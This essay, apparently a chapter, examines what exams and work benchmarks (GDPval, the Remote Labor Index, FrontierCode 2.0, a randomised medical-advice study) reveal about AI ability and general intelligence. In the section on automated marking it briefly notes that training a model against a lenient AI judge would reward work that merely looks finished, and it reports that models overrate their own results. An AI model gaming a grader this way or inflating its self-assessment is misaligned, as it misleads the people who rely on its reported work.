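A more basic objection, which applies however high a model's percentile, is that professional work differs from answering exam questions. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." That is true of human lawyers too, and the exam is still useful for them, so anyone making this objection needs to explain why an exam that works for people might not work for machines.

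### What an exam leaves out

The reason is that an exam lasts only a few hours, and its questions have to separate strong candidates from weak ones. If a proportion p of the candidates answer a question correctly, the variance of their scores on it is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them are right, about 0.01 when 99 percent are right, and zero when everyone is. A question that everyone gets right doesn't help the examiner rank candidates, so it wastes time, however important the skill may be. Bar exams, for example, don't check whether candidates can remember what a client told them the day before.

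Examiners therefore test what people find hard and assume that candidates can do what people find easy. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, warns that we can't make the same assumption about machines. In his example, a program might correctly answer a school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but be unable to say whether a watermelon can be folded. The best models can now answer the watermelon question, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that example. He also points out that tests for people don't reward the answer "I don't know", although professionals often need to give it. First Proof uses negative marks to try to fix this.

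An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a job requires 100 skills, of which the exam tests the 20 hardest, and every human candidate has the other 80. A machine has all 20 of the hardest skills, so it gets full marks, but it has only 60 of the 80 easier ones. If each task at work needs ten of the 100 skills, chosen at random, the machine will have all ten for only about one task in ten.

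This is an old problem. Feigenbaum recalls a program from more than 60 years ago that did better on a standardised geometry test than any of the thousands of high-school students who took it. The program could only prove theorems in plane geometry.

Exam scores may still be a reasonable guide to which of two models is better. David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, thinks benchmark results can help to compare models, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. But he sees few guarantees that a model which passes a bar or medical exam will perform like an expert in messy conditions. Zhu's finding that the same models tend to do well on academic and work benchmarks supports using benchmarks to compare models.

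Roig is less confident even about comparisons between models. He tested 35 model configurations on routine office tasks, such as searching files and querying databases, and found that conventional benchmark rankings predicted the results poorly. Newer Llama and Qwen models didn't always beat older ones. But his company has an interest in selling its own benchmark. His results also may not apply to the strongest systems, because nearly all the models he tested were available for anyone to download.

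### Medical advice with and without a user

In a randomised study described in Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues compared how the same language models performed alone and when people used them. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and used ten medical scenarios, covering conditions such as a cold, anaemia or gallstones. Participants had to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

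On their own, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group. In the 30 conversations the researchers read, participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back.

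The study is good evidence about what happens when people use these models, because the researchers assigned participants at random and registered their plan in advance. Access to the models didn't help the participants. A hospital that had looked only at the 94.9 percent figure would have expected a very different result.

The study provides less clear evidence about ability. A model working alone received the whole scenario, whereas participants typed in whatever seemed important to them. Real patients also leave things out, and a good doctor asks about them. A model that doesn't ask lacks part of a doctor's ability, and a written exam can't test for this because it supplies the relevant facts. But some participants may have received the right answer and ignored it, which would reveal little about what the model could do.

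Another group of participants, typing their questions to a human doctor through the same chat window, would have helped to separate these explanations. If they had identified 90 percent of the conditions, most of the fault would lie with the models. If they had identified only 40 percent, it would lie mainly with the participants or with typed conversation as a way to practise medicine.

Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3 percent of the time, so user error doesn't explain that result. They were much better at naming the condition, but someone with chest pain mainly needs to know whether to call an ambulance. All three models date from 2024, so these figures don't show how well current models would do.

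### Benchmarks of paid work

Other researchers test machines on samples of professional work instead of exams. For GDPval, OpenAI had experienced professionals devise 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives examples such as preparing a quote for medical equipment and compiling a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts compare the machine's work with a professional's. By February 2026, they preferred the best model's work in 60 percent of comparisons and called another 14 percent a tie.

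More recent rankings compare models only with one another. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with an Elo rating of 1866, but the next two models were within ten points, well inside the margin of error. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5's lead of 266 points over the reference model means it should win about 82 percent of their comparisons. But the reference is another AI model, so the rating doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 works as well as a professional.

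Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 real projects from the freelance website Upwork, including product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best system met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent (38 projects) in July 2026.

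FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, has 132 tasks in real open-source software projects. It grades each change on whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for the code, would merge it. This is stricter than checking that the program runs, because a maintainer can reject working code that nobody else can understand. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 49.1 percent for the model, the highest in its comparison.

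OpenAI's o3 answered just over a quarter of FrontierMath's problems when the company announced the model in December 2024. By September 2026 models had reached 94 percent, according to a review of AI forecasts by the writer Benjamin Todd. Artificial Analysis already lists a refined and updated edition of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities that was meant to be the final academic test of its kind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years.

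| Benchmark | What counts as success | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | The answer is correct | 94% (September 2026) |
| GDPval | Experts rate the work as good as a professional's or better | 74% (February 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | The maintainer would merge the change | 49.1% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the work as at least equal to the freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |

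These percentages are not on a common scale. A second freelancer as good as the first would score below 100 percent on the Remote Labor Index, because some of their work would be a little worse than the first's. Hardly any mathematician could score 94 percent on FrontierMath. Compared with people, the models are therefore even more uneven than they appear in the table.

The top scores on the two general benchmarks of paid work also differed widely in February 2026, at 74 percent on GDPval and about 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while Remote Labor Index tasks mostly involve producing visual or audio work. Claims that AI can or can't do "expert work" should therefore specify the kind of work.

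Another part of the difference is that a computer can mark FrontierMath, but the Center for AI Safety hasn't managed to automate the marking of freelance projects. It built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, whose combined success rate was 3.3 percent. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25 percent. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. A developer who trained a model to score well with this judge would partly be training it to produce work that looks finished.

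### Missing ability, or missing context and tools

A machine might fall short at work because it lacks general ability, or because it lacks things any employee has, such as proper software, background knowledge of the firm and access to its systems. Wang, one of Ren's co-authors, favours the second explanation, and some evidence supports it. Brand and Burnham found that the first tests on the Remote Labor Index gave models only an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. Programs such as Photoshop wouldn't run on the desktop the models used.

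The Center for AI Safety has since removed most of these handicaps. Each model now gets up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when a task needs one. Fable 5 still fell short on 84 percent of the projects. It also scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, which had the same software, so the quality of the model clearly matters. (Fable 5's budget was $150 a project and Opus 4.8's was $50, mainly because Fable 5 costs more to run.)

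Missing context explains even less of this gap, because the organisers kept only projects with complete instructions and files, and left out any that required direct contact with the client. Missing context probably explains much more in an ordinary office. Brand and Burnham point out that these benchmarks leave out a company's policies, processes and strategy, as well as the conversations in which people work out what a client wants. They expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time checking the results, without handing over whole jobs.

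Models still make mistakes when reading long documents, a task that needs neither special software nor inside knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports results on GDP.pdf, a test that uses 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. In September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met all of the experts' criteria on only 33.2 percent of the tasks. This rule gives no credit for near misses. If a task has 12 criteria and a model has an independent 91 percent chance of meeting each, it will meet all 12 only about a third of the time. But professionals also work to strict standards, and one wrong clause can make an otherwise good contract unacceptable.

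The freelance results suggest gaps in particular abilities, especially seeing, hearing and operating graphical software, rather than a general lack of ability. If ability were lacking in general, models might do worse on projects that take people longer, since these usually involve more planning and more chances to go wrong. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline. Models could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. Such gaps would lower a machine's score on the ten-ability definition by Hendrycks, another of Ren's co-authors. They would matter much less to Chen and colleagues, who require only enough breadth.

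The models' tendency to overrate their own work is a harder failure to classify. To correct for it, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspects each result as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes, which improved the results. A freelancer who can't tell that a ring looks unprofessional has a problem that better drawing software won't fix. But the critic is also an AI agent, so AI could already spot at least some of the faults, and the new set-up made use of that ability.

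To learn how much of the gap comes from the set-up, researchers could give experienced designers the same written brief and free software as the machine, with no chance to ask questions, and have the same evaluators judge the results. The set-up would account for most of the gap if the designers succeeded only 30 percent of the time, but for little of it if they succeeded 80 percent of the time.

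### Whether doing the job would be enough

A machine that got a perfect score on all these work benchmarks would be extremely useful, but being good at a job is narrower than having general intelligence. Feigenbaum spent decades building expert systems, programs that combine rules of reasoning with a large store of specialist knowledge. He said that some performed at a world-class level and that NATO's air operations centre made important use of one during the Bosnian campaign, but that none of them would pass the Turing test.

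It would be much harder to deny that a machine had general intelligence if it could do 44 occupations than if it could do a single job. General intelligence can't require doing all 44, because hardly any person could. MIRI makes the same point about a long list of vocational exams. But a machine trained separately for each occupation could score just as well, and on Chollet's view its scores would then show little except skill.

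Defining AGI in terms of work would avoid this objection. Sarma and colleagues define it mainly as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. A perfect score on a broad enough benchmark would then come close to showing that a system is AGI. But the definition leaves out most unpaid uses of intelligence, such as bringing up children or settling a quarrel. Science News describes how the idea of AGI narrowed as robotics lagged behind computing. It first covered any human task, including making coffee and fixing a car, then only tasks done at a computer, and more recently only the economically valuable ones. Removing tasks from the definition because machines couldn't do them should not count as progress toward general intelligence.

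When the buggy whip trade in Nilsson's example collapsed, the whip makers presumably found other work, and their general intelligence showed more in learning it than in how well they had made whips. A better employment test could give a machine a job that didn't exist when its training ended and measure how quickly it learned.
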